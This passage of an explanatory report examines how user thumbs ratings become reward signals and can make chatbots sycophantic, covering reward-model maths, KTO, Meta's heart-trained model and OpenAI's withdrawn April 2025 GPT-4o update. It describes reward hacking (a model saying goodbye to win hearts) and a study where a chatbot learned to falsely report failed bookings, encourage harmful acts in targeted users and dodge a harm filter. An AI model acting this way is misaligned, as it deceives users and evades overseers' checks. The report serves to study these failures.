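But a chatbot can change someone's mind and still lose their approval, at least on moral and political questions. Rathje and colleagues found that the disagreeing chatbots made people's attitudes less extreme and less certain, even though people called those chatbots biased and preferred the others. In Naveed and Fain's study, people were less satisfied with the accuracy-first version, but they became less confident of their opinion in 13.9% of discussions with it, compared with 3.6% for the version without instructions. Cheng and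 colleagues found that 75% of people who had heard criticism apologised or admitted fault when they wrote to the other person in the dispute, compared with 50% of those who had heard endorsement, even though the criticism got lower ratings.

The table lists the studies roughly in order of how closely they resemble thumbs ratings of factual claims.

| Study | Who gave the ratings | Kind of claim | Result | Main weakness |
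|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues, 2026 | Claude users, in 563,612 rated conversations | Beliefs about reality, including delusions and other people's motives | Positivity rate above the 79.8% average when Claude validated questionable or false beliefs | No comparison answer, and ordinary factual slips left out |
| Bo and colleagues | 24 novices using two chatbots | Technical facts | Equal ratings for the more and less sycophantic chatbot | Too few people to detect a modest preference |
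| Carro | 100 paid participants | General knowledge | 58% consistently followed an agreeing chatbot, against 94% for ordinary ChatGPT | Exaggerated agreement, and 70 other participants excluded |
| Sharma and colleagues, 2024 | Paid raters | Mixed requests, and a separate test of misconceptions | Agreement helped predict preferences, but people tended to prefer true corrections | Raters saw both answers and did not necessarily share the mistake |
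| Naveed and Fain | 200 paid participants | Policy opinions | Lower satisfaction and trust for the accuracy-first chatbot, and no gain from extra agreement | Manner and agreement changed together |
| Rathje and colleagues | 3,285 participants | Political opinions | People preferred agreeing chatbots and thought them unbiased | The opposing chatbot challenged people whether or not they were right |
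| Sun | 224 participants | The user's stated position | Adapting to the user raised trust in a neutral chatbot and lowered it in a complimentary one | Measured trust, not ratings of single answers |
| Cheng and colleagues | 2,405 participants | Whether the user behaved well in a conflict | Endorsement raised quality ratings by 0.46 to 0.90 points out of 7 | No factual claims and no neutral reply |

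## How ratings become a reward and change what a model asserts

Even a slight preference among users for agreement can change a chatbot if training acts on it consistently. Companies can use thumbs ratings to train a reward model, which then trains the chatbot, or they can train the chatbot directly on the rated answers. Both use unpaired feedback, meaning each rating applies to a single answer.

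### Predicting the rating

A reward model for thumbs ratings is usually a classifier, a language model adapted to read a conversation and give the probability *p* that the user will click thumbs-up on the last answer. Developers train it to minimise the cross-entropy loss, which for one rating is

loss = −[*s* log *p* + (1 − *s*) log(1 − *p*)]

Here *s* is 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 for a thumbs-down. If the classifier predicts 0.9, the loss is 0.11 when the user clicks thumbs-up and 2.30 when the user clicks thumbs-down, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses.

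When many users rate the same answer, the prediction with the lowest total loss is the answer's positivity rate. In the earlier example of self-selection, the correct answer got 4 thumbs-up and 6 thumbs-down, and the false one got 5 thumbs-up and no thumbs-down. A perfectly trained classifier would score the correct answer 0.4 and the false one 1. More training would not change these scores, because they already minimize the loss.

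Some companies also count a missing rating as negative. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained the models behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. One classifier predicts whether a user will react with a thumbs-up emoji, and *s* is 0 whenever the user does not, so a satisfied user who clicks nothing counts the same as a dissatisfied one.

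Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, analyse this problem for signals such as copying an answer. In their model, as in the earlier formula for the positivity rate, the probability of a click is the probability that the user likes the answer multiplied by the probability that a user who likes it clicks. The second probability varies with the request. In their example, people copy good answers to knowledge questions but seldom copy casual conversation, however much they enjoy it. Suppose 90% of readers like an explanation of a tax rule and 0.5% of those click, while 50% like a birthday poem and 2% of those click. The explanation gets a click from 0.45% of its readers and the poem from 1%, so the classifier would score the poem more than twice as high.

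Wang and colleagues proposed a way to estimate the two chances separately and tested it on existing preference data with simulated clicks. Like other corrections for selection bias, it can estimate only what users like.

### Happy users and easy prompts

A thumbs-up at the end of a long conversation may have little to do with the last answer. Han and colleagues point out that it could also reflect earlier answers or the user's own messages. Their classifier read up to ten turns of conversation. If people who have just written "thanks, that worked" tend to give the next answer a thumbs-up, a classifier can predict their ratings without learning anything about that answer. It may then score a mediocre answer to a cheerful user above a good answer to an irritable one. It can also learn that answers about recipes get better ratings than answers about tax. Paired comparisons avoid both problems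 because the same user compares two answers to the same prompt.

Han and colleagues tested how much accuracy a reward model loses when it is trained on single answers instead of pairs. They took a public set of paired preferences, kept one randomly chosen answer from each pair, and labelled it good or bad. A classifier trained on these answers was only 3% less accurate at choosing between two answers than a model trained on pairs, and the difference became marginal with more than 100,000 examples.

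This is encouraging, but the random choice made good and bad answers equally likely for every prompt. With real ratings, the classifier could improve its predictions by recognising happy users or easy prompts, but here that would not have helped. The experiment shows that unpaired data can work well when the conversation before the answer does not predict the rating.

The confusion does less harm if the training system compares only answers to the same prompt, because a bonus for cheerful users then applies equally to every answer and cancels out. The classifier may still have learned less about the answers than it should have. The confusion does more harm when a company selects training examples across prompts. Nie and colleagues used the thumbs-up classifier to help select examples, generating several answers to each prompt and keeping the best one only if its score passed a fixed threshold.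 Such a threshold could admit weak answers from cheerful conversations and exclude good ones from difficult ones.

Nie and colleagues considered user signals noisy even after extensive filtering, so they relied mainly on trained annotators. They describe how to use user signals effectively in reinforcement learning as an open question. Researchers are still pursuing the approach. *WildReward* (2026) describes a reward model trained without pairs on 186,000 instances of feedback from WildChat conversations.

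### BlenderBot 3x

BlenderBot 3x, which Meta released in 2023, is an early example of a chatbot trained with the help of thumbs ratings. Xu and colleagues tried several training methods on a small version of its predecessor. They scored each trained model's replies by how much the wording overlapped with reference replies from members of their lab.

| Training method | Overlap with reference replies |
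|---|---|
| No training on the ratings | 16.5 |
| Users' thumbs ratings used directly | 15.2 |
| Labels from a reward model trained on users' ratings | 16.8 |
| Labels from a reward model also trained on crowdworkers' judgments and safety data | 17.5 |
| The same, repeated for a second round | 17.8 |

Using the ratings directly made the replies less like the reference replies. The ratings became useful once the researchers trained a reward model on them and used it to label the chatbot's other messages as good or bad. This gave the researchers many more examples and may also have reduced some of the noise.

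The best results for BlenderBot 3x depended on crowdworkers' judgments as well as users' ratings, so the ratings alone cannot explain all of its improvement. Overlap in wording is also a poor measure of truth, because a reply can share most of its words with a correct one and still get the crucial fact wrong.

### Training without a reward model

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, introduced a method that trains a chatbot directly on answers labelled good or bad. The name stands for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, after two psychologists who studied how people value gains and losses. For each rated answer, the method calculates how much training has changed the answer's probability:

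*r* = log(current probability of the answer / probability before training)

It compares *r* with *z*, an estimate of how far the model has moved from its starting point overall. If thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs have equal weight, the loss is

loss for a thumbs-up = 1 − σ(β(*r* − *z*))

loss for a thumbs-down = 1 − σ(β(*z* − *r*))

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how quickly the loss levels off. Training makes approved answers more likely and disapproved answers less likely, relative to the overall shift.

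In tests on models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters, KTO matched or outperformed DPO, a widely used method that needs pairs of answers. KTO still beat DPO when Ethayarajh and colleagues kept only one answer to each prompt. But the labels came from existing preference datasets, not from users of a live chatbot. KTO also makes a mediocre answer more likely if a cheerful user approves of it, because there is no better answer to the same prompt to compare it with.

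Because the loss levels off, KTO largely ignores ratings that conflict strongly with what the model has already learned. Ethayarajh and colleagues see this as a possible advantage, since such ratings are often mistakes, but acknowledge that the model could also fail to learn something important. If training has already made the model much more likely to repeat a popular error, a thumbs-down from the one user who knows better would have little effect, even though it is the most informative rating the company has.

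### What Meta's model learned from hearts

Han and colleagues then trained a chatbot on predicted hearts and tested it on users of Meta AI, who give a heart by pressing and holding a reply. They chose hearts over thumbs-ups partly because hearts better predicted whether a new user would still be active in the second week. They trained the classifier that predicts hearts on a million examples, 100,000 of which had received a heart. This 10% share, a hundred times the natural rate of about 0.1%, gave the classifier more positive examples to learn from.

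In pairs of later replies where only one had received a heart, the classifier scored that one higher 85% of the time. Some of this accuracy could come from recognising the type of conversation, since hearts were concentrated in emotional chats, recommendations and personal writing. In a more convincing test, the researchers had ten versions of the chatbot answer the same 10,000 prompts. The classifier's average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in hearts when users tried those versions. Because the prompts were identical, the classifier must have learned something about the replies.

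The researchers then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter model that differed only in the weight given to hearts. They A/B tested the versions on randomly chosen users, with at least a million prompts per version.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

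Hearts are so rare that the 28% increase amounts to about 280 more per million replies. The smaller gain is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 19%. That interval may be too narrow, because it assumes the prompts are independent and one person may have sent several.

The trained models' replies were more cheerful and had more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. But the helpfulness score fell by 4% at the lower weight and 16% at the higher one. The models also gave slightly more unsafe replies to prompts designed to provoke them.

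The goodbyes are an example of reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward in a way its designers did not intend. People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to get one. The model trained with the highest weight on hearts began ending conversations unnecessarily. In one case, a user typed gibberish several times and the chatbot said goodbye each time. Both models trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

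The most important result for factual claims is in an appendix, where Han and colleagues report that the heart classifier was poor at distinguishing factual from non-factual answers. From a hundred thousand hearts, it had apparently learned a lot about warmth but very little about accuracy, and they concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone or style. Users gave hearts to some factual answers, but the researchers describe these as answers that users perceived to be correct.

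A classifier that scores true and false answers alike does not directly encourage errors, but it leaves only the other rewards to encourage accuracy. Of those, helpfulness is the most likely to reflect accuracy, and it fell as the weight on hearts rose. The researchers' metrics for the three models do not include factual accuracy, so we don't know whether accuracy also fell. They recommend checking factuality separately before releasing a model.

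Hearts may be an unusually emotional signal, but Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM Hypnosis* that training on other user ratings can alter a model's factual assertions as well as its tone.

### How training magnifies a small preference

If a reward model does score a false answer higher than a true one, the effect on the chatbot depends on how hard the company trains it to raise its score. Developers commonly train the chatbot to maximise

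average reward − β × distance from the starting model

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the probabilities of the chatbot's answers have changed. A large β keeps the chatbot close to its starting point, while a small β lets it move further in search of reward. (KTO's β has a similar effect, but the two are on different scales.) The best solution to this problem has a simple form, which Ethayarajh and colleagues also give:

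trained probability ∝ starting probability × e^(reward/β)

Suppose the starting model correctly says that people use their whole brain 90% of the time, and repeats the 10% myth the rest of the time. Let the reward for each answer be how likely the user thinks it is to be right. The earlier user who was 80% sure of the myth gave a confirming answer a 0.94 chance and a correcting answer a 0.50 chance, so the reward gap in favour of the false answer is 0.44. With only two possible answers, the formula becomes

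odds of a correct answer after training = odds before training × e^(−gap/β)

The odds that the chatbot is right start at 9 to 1. If β is 0.2, training multiplies them by e^(−2.2), or about 0.11, which makes them about even, so the chatbot is right about 50% of the time. With the same users and ratings but a β of 0.1, training multiplies the odds by e^(−4.4), or about 0.012, and the chatbot is right only about 10% of the time.

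If a company trains the chatbot again on the same preference, using the already trained version as the new starting point, the odds shrink by the same factor a second time. Two rounds with β at 0.2 therefore shrink the odds as much as one round with β at 0.1.

The starting model's confidence also matters. A chatbot that was right 99.9% of the time would still be right 99% of the time after training with β at 0.2, while one that was right 60% of the time would fall to 14%. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia derive a more general form of this result in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026). Training on ratings is therefore most likely to introduce errors on subjects where the model was already unsure, and few users may be able to correct it on those subjects.

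This simplified calculation assumes that training reaches the best solution and that the reward model predicts users' reactions perfectly. It also allows only two answers, but a real chatbot might correct a user tactfully enough to earn as much approval as it would by agreeing. A separate reward for accuracy would reduce the gap or reverse it.

Reward models become less reliable as training moves the chatbot away from the answers they were trained on. Nie and colleagues saw this in the twelfth version of their model. Their reward model for user conversations scored its replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, which was unusually high. Judged by reward alone, this version would have looked like their best, but the A/B test found that engagement among active users fell by 2.9%. They have since treated figures above 65% as a warning.

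Shapira and colleagues also tested whether real reward models favour responses that agree with a user's factual errors. They took questions with known answers and added a remark from the user suggesting a wrong answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing responses got the higher average score.

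They then tested whether selecting high-scoring responses had the predicted effect. On prompts where the reward model scored agreement above correction, choosing the top-scoring response from a larger set made it more likely to repeat the user's mistake. On the other prompts, a larger set made a correction more likely. So the same training method can reduce errors on one question and increase them on another, depending on which answer the reward model scores higher.

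These reward models were not trained on thumbs ratings. Shapira and colleagues, like Schulman, expect the bias to be stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the response, but they present this as a conjecture and did not test it.

### Whose belief the chatbot adopts

Users disagree about facts, so the reward model has to combine their preferences. Suppose a share *q* of users believe the myth as firmly as the user above, and everyone else believes the truth just as firmly. Believers produce a gap of 0.44 in favour of the myth, and the others a gap of 0.44 against it. A reward model that cannot tell who is asking will learn the average:

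average gap = 0.44*q* − 0.44(1 − *q*) = 0.44(2*q* − 1)

The table shows how often the chatbot is right after training if it was right 90% of the time before.

| Users who believe the myth | Average gap in favour of the myth | Correct after training, β = 0.2 | Correct after training, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.264 | 97% | 99% |
| 40% | −0.088 | 93% | 96% |
| 50% | 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 60% | 0.088 | 85% | 79% |
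| 80% | 0.264 | 71% | 39% |
| 100% | 0.44 | 50% | 10% |

Training on users' ratings makes the chatbot more accurate when most users are right and pushes it towards their error when most are wrong. With strong enough training, the majority belief becomes the chatbot's more common answer. With weaker training, a narrow majority may not be enough to overcome what the model already knows. With β at 0.1, the myth becomes the more common answer only if more than about 75% of users believe it.

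Ethayarajh and colleagues prove a related result for KTO. When people give contradictory feedback on two answers and good and bad labels have equal weight, each update makes the majority's preferred answer relatively more likely. They warn that this could be unfair to minorities. On factual questions, it could also make the model more or less accurate, depending on how well informed the majority is.

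The result changes if the other users have no opinion, because they would give both answers the same reward and so would not offset the believers. If 20% of users believe the myth and 80% have no view, the average gap is 0.44 × 0.2, or 0.088 in favour of the myth. The gap would be the same if 60% believed the myth and the other 40% firmly believed the truth.

So far, the chatbot has had to give everyone the same answer. But users often reveal their beliefs in the question or earlier in the conversation, and some chatbots remember past chats. If both the reward model and the chatbot can use this information, training can teach the chatbot to give each user the answer they prefer. Users who believe the false claim then get the correct answer 50% of the time with β at 0.2, or 10% with β at 0.1, while users who know the truth get it at least 99% of the time.

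When a chatbot can identify which users believe a myth, the harm is greatest for people who are wrong about something most users know. If only 20% of users believe the myth and the chatbot cannot identify them, they still get the correct answer at least 97% of the time, because other users' ratings favor it. Once the chatbot can identify them, those ratings no longer protect them from the wrong answer.

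### Simulated users who reward bad behaviour

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a chatbot would learn to treat users differently in this way. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training. Other language models simulated the users it talked to and supplied the equivalent of thumbs ratings. The researchers trained the chatbot on these ratings with KTO, then repeated the process until the ratings stopped improving.

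They created four kinds of conversation in which users would reward bad behaviour.

| Conversation | What users rewarded | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for something harmful they wanted to do | To encourage it |
| Booking a trip with a tool that failed out of sight | Not being told about the failure | To claim the booking had succeeded, or to discourage the trip |
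| Advice on trying something harmful | Advice that led them to try it and enjoy it | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Political questions | Agreement with their views | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. The booking result is the most relevant to factual claims, because whether a ticket exists is a matter of fact. The user could not see that the booking had failed, so a false report of success got a better rating than the truth.

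In the therapy conversations, the researchers then made most users reward sensible advice. Even when only 2% of users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging harmful behaviour, it learned to recognise those users from background details in the conversation and encourage the behaviour, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The result held even when the descriptions of these users no longer portrayed them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot.

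The size of the 2% group hardly mattered because the chatbot could tell users apart. Otherwise, the ratings of the other 98% should have overwhelmed those of the 2%, as in the calculation above. Williams and colleagues note that a chatbot usually knows nothing about the paid annotator who will judge its answer. It can exploit weaknesses that annotators share, but it cannot adapt to each one.

Averages also hid the problem. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change after training, and when only 2% of users rewarded harmful behaviour, the tests showed no difference between the trained model and the original. A company that relied on such tests could release the chatbot without noticing how it behaved towards a small group of users.

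Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. Adding safety examples did little in the therapy conversations, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. The researchers also used another language model to filter out conversations it flagged as harmful before they were used for training. This often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying about success and learned to talk users out of booking instead, which the filter was less likely to catch.

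The researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so the experiments cannot show how many real users would do so. They describe the advice scenario as unrealistic, and the 2% result concerns encouragement of harmful choices, not mistaken beliefs. On factual questions, though, a chatbot may not need background details to infer what a user wants to hear, because the question itself can reveal it. For example, someone who asks how to unlock the other 90% of their brain shows which answer they expect.

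## The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI trained a new version of GPT-4o, the default model for most ChatGPT users, partly on thumbs ratings. These ratings came from real users, whereas Williams and colleagues had to invent users who rewarded bad behaviour. OpenAI released the new version to everyone and began withdrawing it three days later because it was sycophantic.

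### From release to withdrawal

OpenAI put GPT-4o into ChatGPT in May 2024 and released five major updates to it over the next year. For each update, engineers test many small changes to the training separately, combine them into a single model and evaluate the result. OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong with the April update. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) later reconstructed the events for The New York Times from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, some of them anonymous. OpenAI staff came to call the new version HH, and the one it replaced was GG.

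| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late March | OpenAI releases GG |
| Thursday, April 24 | OpenAI starts rolling out HH |
| Friday, April 25 | The rollout finishes, and chief executive Sam Altman announces that it "improved both intelligence and personality" |
| Saturday and Sunday, April 26 and 27 | Users complain about flattery while OpenAI monitors early use, and by Sunday the company decides to go back to GG |
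| Late on Sunday, April 27 | OpenAI changes the system prompt to limit the damage |
| Monday, April 28 | OpenAI begins a full rollback, which takes about 24 hours |
| Tuesday, April 29 | OpenAI publishes its first account |
| Friday, May 2 | OpenAI publishes its second, longer account |

The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a model receives before the user's first message. OpenAI could change it quickly because doing so requires no retraining. Replacing the model took longer because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems.

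Most of the complaints were about praise. Users said that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses, and when one jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, it replied that the idea had potential. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats a more serious example from Bloomberg, in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating their hunger, which ChatGPT wrote.

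Going back to the earlier version, GG, did not end the sycophancy. Altman had posted that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of those updates. OpenAI kept it to preserve its gains in mathematics, science and coding.

According to OpenAI's second account, the company introduced a new reward based on thumbs ratings in the April update. If so, GG's sycophancy shows that ChatGPT was already sycophantic before that reward existed, and the reward may have worsened the problem but did not start it.

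### OpenAI's two explanations

OpenAI's short first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, gives one main cause. The company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" while trying to make the model's default personality more intuitive and effective, and had not fully allowed for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. As a result, the model gave answers that were insincere and too supportive.

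In its second, more technical account, OpenAI said the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, changes to memory (the feature that lets ChatGPT draw on a user's past conversations) and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that each may have contributed to the sycophancy when combined with the others.

The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had until then limited sycophancy. It added that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and that this had probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy.

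The thumbs ratings could have made the model more sycophantic in two ways. If OpenAI reduced the primary signal's share of the total reward to make room for them, training would have discouraged sycophancy less, even if users were indifferent to it. If users preferred agreeable answers, the ratings would also have rewarded sycophancy directly. Only the second effect would be evidence of a bias in what users approve of. OpenAI did not publish the weights of the reward signals or say what the primary signal measures, so outsiders cannot tell how much each effect contributed.

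OpenAI was more tentative about memory, which it had seen make sycophancy worse in some cases, but it had no evidence of a broad effect. Lambert points out that such effects are very hard to test for, because the behaviour of a chatbot with memory depends on each user's history, and a company would have to create test personas covering the whole range of normal use. OpenAI did not explain how fresher data might have contributed.

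Both accounts could be true, but they suggest different remedies. If OpenAI relied on the wrong kind of feedback, it should give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, as it promised on April 29. If it balanced the rewards wrongly, it should restore the influence of the primary signal.

Long-term satisfaction would help only with factual errors that users eventually discover, such as bad tax advice. Someone who leaves a conversation still believing that people use only 10% of their brains may never learn that this is false, and so may be just as satisfied a year later.

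It is also unclear from the accounts how new the use of thumbs ratings was. Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about language models, was surprised that OpenAI appeared to be using them this way for the first time, after collecting them for years. But in its first account, OpenAI described thumbs feedback as one of the signals it used to teach its models how to apply the Model Spec. Perhaps it had previously used the ratings only indirectly, as when it used reports of false answers to help train GPT-4, and made them a separate reward in April.

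Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams met on the Monday after the release to examine how they had made the update, and concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. OpenAI was less direct about the role of ratings in public four days later, when it still described its explanation as an early assessment. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* also attributes the problem to heavier weights on user satisfaction, and calls the result reward hacking because the model learned to please customers immediately instead of helping them.

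Lambert thinks the reward model for thumbs ratings was probably too easy to exploit. He argues that reinforcement learning with several rewards always improves the simplest one. "Always" is probably too strong, since in Meta's experiment with hearts, helpfulness fell gradually as the weight on hearts rose. The damage from a thumbs reward therefore depends on its weight, which OpenAI has not disclosed for the withdrawn update.

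The most direct way to find the cause of the sycophancy would be to train the same update without the reward based on thumbs ratings and compare the two versions, but OpenAI reported no such comparison in either of its accounts. The company had tested its changes separately before combining them, but its review process had no test for sycophancy, so a change could look beneficial on its own and still make the model more sycophantic.

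### Why the review missed it

Before releasing an update, OpenAI ran four kinds of check.

| Check | What it covered | Result for HH |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests on fixed sets of prompts | Mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mainly direct harm by malicious users, plus high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health | Among the best of the candidate versions |
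| Expert spot checks, or "vibe checks" | How the model felt in use | Some testers thought it was slightly off |
| A/B test on a small number of users | Thumbs ratings, choices between two answers, and usage | Users liked it and were more likely to return daily |

None of these checks measured sycophancy, although the problem was well known. A researcher had described the risk in 2021, and Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022. OpenAI's Model Spec discouraged sycophancy. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but the company had not made their work part of the release process. Its offline tests were too narrow to catch the behaviour.

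The A/B test was a poor safeguard because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. If training on thumbs ratings makes a model better at getting thumbs-ups, more thumbs-ups in an A/B test show that the training worked, but not whether the answers became more useful or just more flattering. Meta's researchers also measured helpfulness, so they could see that optimising for hearts reduced it. In an A/B test that counted only hearts, their least helpful version would have looked like the best.

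Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users were more likely to come back to HH every day, and by April 2025 the return rate had become an important measure of success for OpenAI. This weakens the explanation in the first account. If short-term feedback was the problem, the return rate should have given some warning because it reflects more than single answers, but it was also higher for the sycophantic version. Perhaps the test was too short for users to tire of the flattery, or perhaps many never would have. OpenAI's accounts don't give the length of the test or the size of its effects.

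The expert testers came closest to finding the problem. According to OpenAI's second account, sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in their hands-on testing, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a more specific warning from Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, which found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users with extravagant language. Three employees said the team created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

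Both descriptions could be true if the team discussed sycophancy informally but never recorded it as a test result. The difference still affects how we should judge the decision to launch, because a vague feeling that something is off is hard to weigh against good test results. If the team had already identified sycophancy, which users complained about a few days later, OpenAI could have tested for it before release, for example by giving HH and GG the same bad business ideas and comparing their replies.

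OpenAI acknowledged that it had to choose between withholding an update with good results and overruling its testers. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call". Lambert is fairly sympathetic, because he estimates that a company checks something like hundreds of measures before a release, and says researchers naturally trust numbers over a gut feeling. He also rejects the theory, held by some respected people in AI, that OpenAI made the model sycophantic on purpose and withdrew it only because of the reaction. He says the people he has talked to who train chatbot behaviour at several companies were not concerned with keeping users hooked.

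His view is harder to reconcile with the role of return rates at OpenAI. If the HH version flattered users and they came back more often, choosing the version with the highest return rate would have favoured flattery, even if nobody at the company intended that.

The complaints after the release don't prove that most users disliked HH. Hill and Valentino-DeVries attribute them to OpenAI's most vocal users, and people who post about a chatbot on social media are self-selected, as are people who click thumbs. Lambert raises the possibility that HH was a better assistant for most purposes and failed mainly in personal reflection and debate. OpenAI monitored user feedback over the weekend, but it did not publish the positivity rate or say which signals led it to withdraw the update. If the rate stayed high, the thumbs ratings would have encouraged the behaviour and then failed to reveal it.

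### Whether the update made ChatGPT less accurate

HH could have done everything OpenAI described, including validating doubts and reinforcing negative emotions, without making a false statement about the world. The best-known examples don't establish whether it made false statements either. Whether a cereal cafe has potential is a judgment about business, and affirmations about hunger are dangerous mainly because they encourage someone to starve.

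There is some reason to think HH had as much factual knowledge as GG. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI chose the A/B test candidates from the versions that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety, and offline results were generally good. But Naveed and Fain found in an experiment that chatbots with equal scores on a knowledge test can differ widely in how readily they give way to a mistaken user, so HH could have done well on OpenAI's tests and still given way easily.

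OpenAI's two accounts include no measure of the update's factual accuracy and no separate test of how the reward based on thumbs ratings affected that accuracy. Before the update, the company had tests for hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) and for deception, but it used them mostly to track progress over time and seldom to decide whether to release a model. Outsiders had little time to run their own tests because the episode lasted about three and a half days.

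A useful test would compare the update with a version trained in the same way but without the thumbs reward. Researchers would ask both versions the same factual questions twice, once neutrally and once after the user has stated a mistaken belief. Suppose, using invented figures, that both versions were right on 90% of neutral questions, but when the user was mistaken, accuracy fell to 65% with the thumbs reward and 80% without it. The reward would then have lowered accuracy with mistaken users by 15 percentage points, and a standard knowledge test would not have shown this drop. Researchers would also need to repeat the test with memory switched on, since a chatbot that remembers a user's beliefs can agree with them even when the question is neutral.

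In some of the later cases, ChatGPT's statements were closer to factual claims. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it told an accountant in New York that he was living in a computer simulation, and a recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a formula that would break the internet. The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died.

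These people came to harm partly because a chatbot confirmed false claims, which Claude also did in some of the highly rated conversations that Anthropic analysed. But HH was in use for only a few days, while Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a problem that lasted through the spring and summer. Altman received the first warning in March, when people emailed him about extraordinary conversations in which ChatGPT seemed to understand them and reveal mysteries of the universe. Much of the harm must therefore have involved other versions of ChatGPT, so the cases cannot show what the new reward did in April.

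The second account gives one reason for concern about accuracy. OpenAI lists correctness among the qualities it tries to reward, but does not say whether correctness is part of the primary signal. If it is, weakening that signal could have made the model less accurate as well as more flattering. If OpenAI rewards correctness separately, the effect on accuracy would depend on whether that reward was stronger than the thumbs reward when a true answer was unwelcome.

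### What OpenAI changed

In its May account, OpenAI committed to treating hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible grounds for blocking a launch, even if the evidence was only rough measurements or testers' impressions, and even if the A/B test looked good. This was the most important change for factual claims. Under that rule, the doubts about HH could have stopped its release. The company also promised to add sycophancy tests to its reviews, give spot checks more weight, improve its offline and A/B tests, and publish the known limitations of each update.

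OpenAI also planned to let volunteers try some versions before release. Volunteers may give more detailed feedback than people who click a thumb, but both groups choose to take part, so they could share the same tastes or mistaken beliefs. The volunteers' feedback would be more useful if OpenAI asked them to check answers against evidence as well as say whether they liked them.

OpenAI also promised more personalisation in April, including a choice of default personalities and a way for users to influence ChatGPT's behaviour with feedback during a conversation. This could reduce the need to find one tone that pleases 500 million weekly users. Personalisation is riskier when it affects factual claims. Users who ask for shorter answers should get them, but objecting to a correction about vaccines should not make the chatbot stop correcting errors.

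In August 2025, OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* that the withdrawn update had sometimes told people what sounded nice instead of what was helpful. The company said it had since "changed how we use feedback" and was working on ways to measure long-term usefulness as well as whether people liked an answer in the moment. It did not say what had changed, whether it still trained models on thumbs ratings, or how much weight those ratings had.

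OpenAI also said in the statement that it cared more about whether people had done what they came to do than about time spent or clicks. For some tasks, that would be a much better guide to accuracy than a thumbs-up, since a user whose program still crashes has not done what they came to do. But a user who came to learn a fact and left with a false one may think they have succeeded. OpenAI still tracked whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT was useful. HH had done well on that measure in its A/B test.

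OpenAI released GPT-5 the same month. The company's *GPT-5 System Card*, a report on the new models' abilities and safety, lists less sycophancy and fewer hallucinations as separate improvements. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the release, quotes OpenAI's sycophancy results. The latest version of GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy on a fixed set of messages chosen to resemble real use and tempt a model into bad responses. Its successor, gpt-5-main, scored 0.052, which is 64% lower. In early live A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common in conversations with free users and 75% less common in those with paying users.

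The online figures address a problem OpenAI had identified in May, when it said its A/B tests lacked the right signals to detect sycophancy. They also agree fairly well with the offline results, so the improvement is less likely to be just a product of the chosen prompts. However, OpenAI compared GPT-5 with the version of GPT-4o then in use, not HH, so the figures don't show how much worse HH was. They also measure sycophancy in general, so a model could improve a lot by praising people less while still accepting their factual mistakes almost as often.

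*GPT-5s Are Alive* calls reducing blatant sycophancy a short-term improvement, but also warns that training against the sycophancy people notice could leave a model with subtler kinds. This is a real risk for factual claims because people in Sun's experiment trusted agreement more when it came without compliments.

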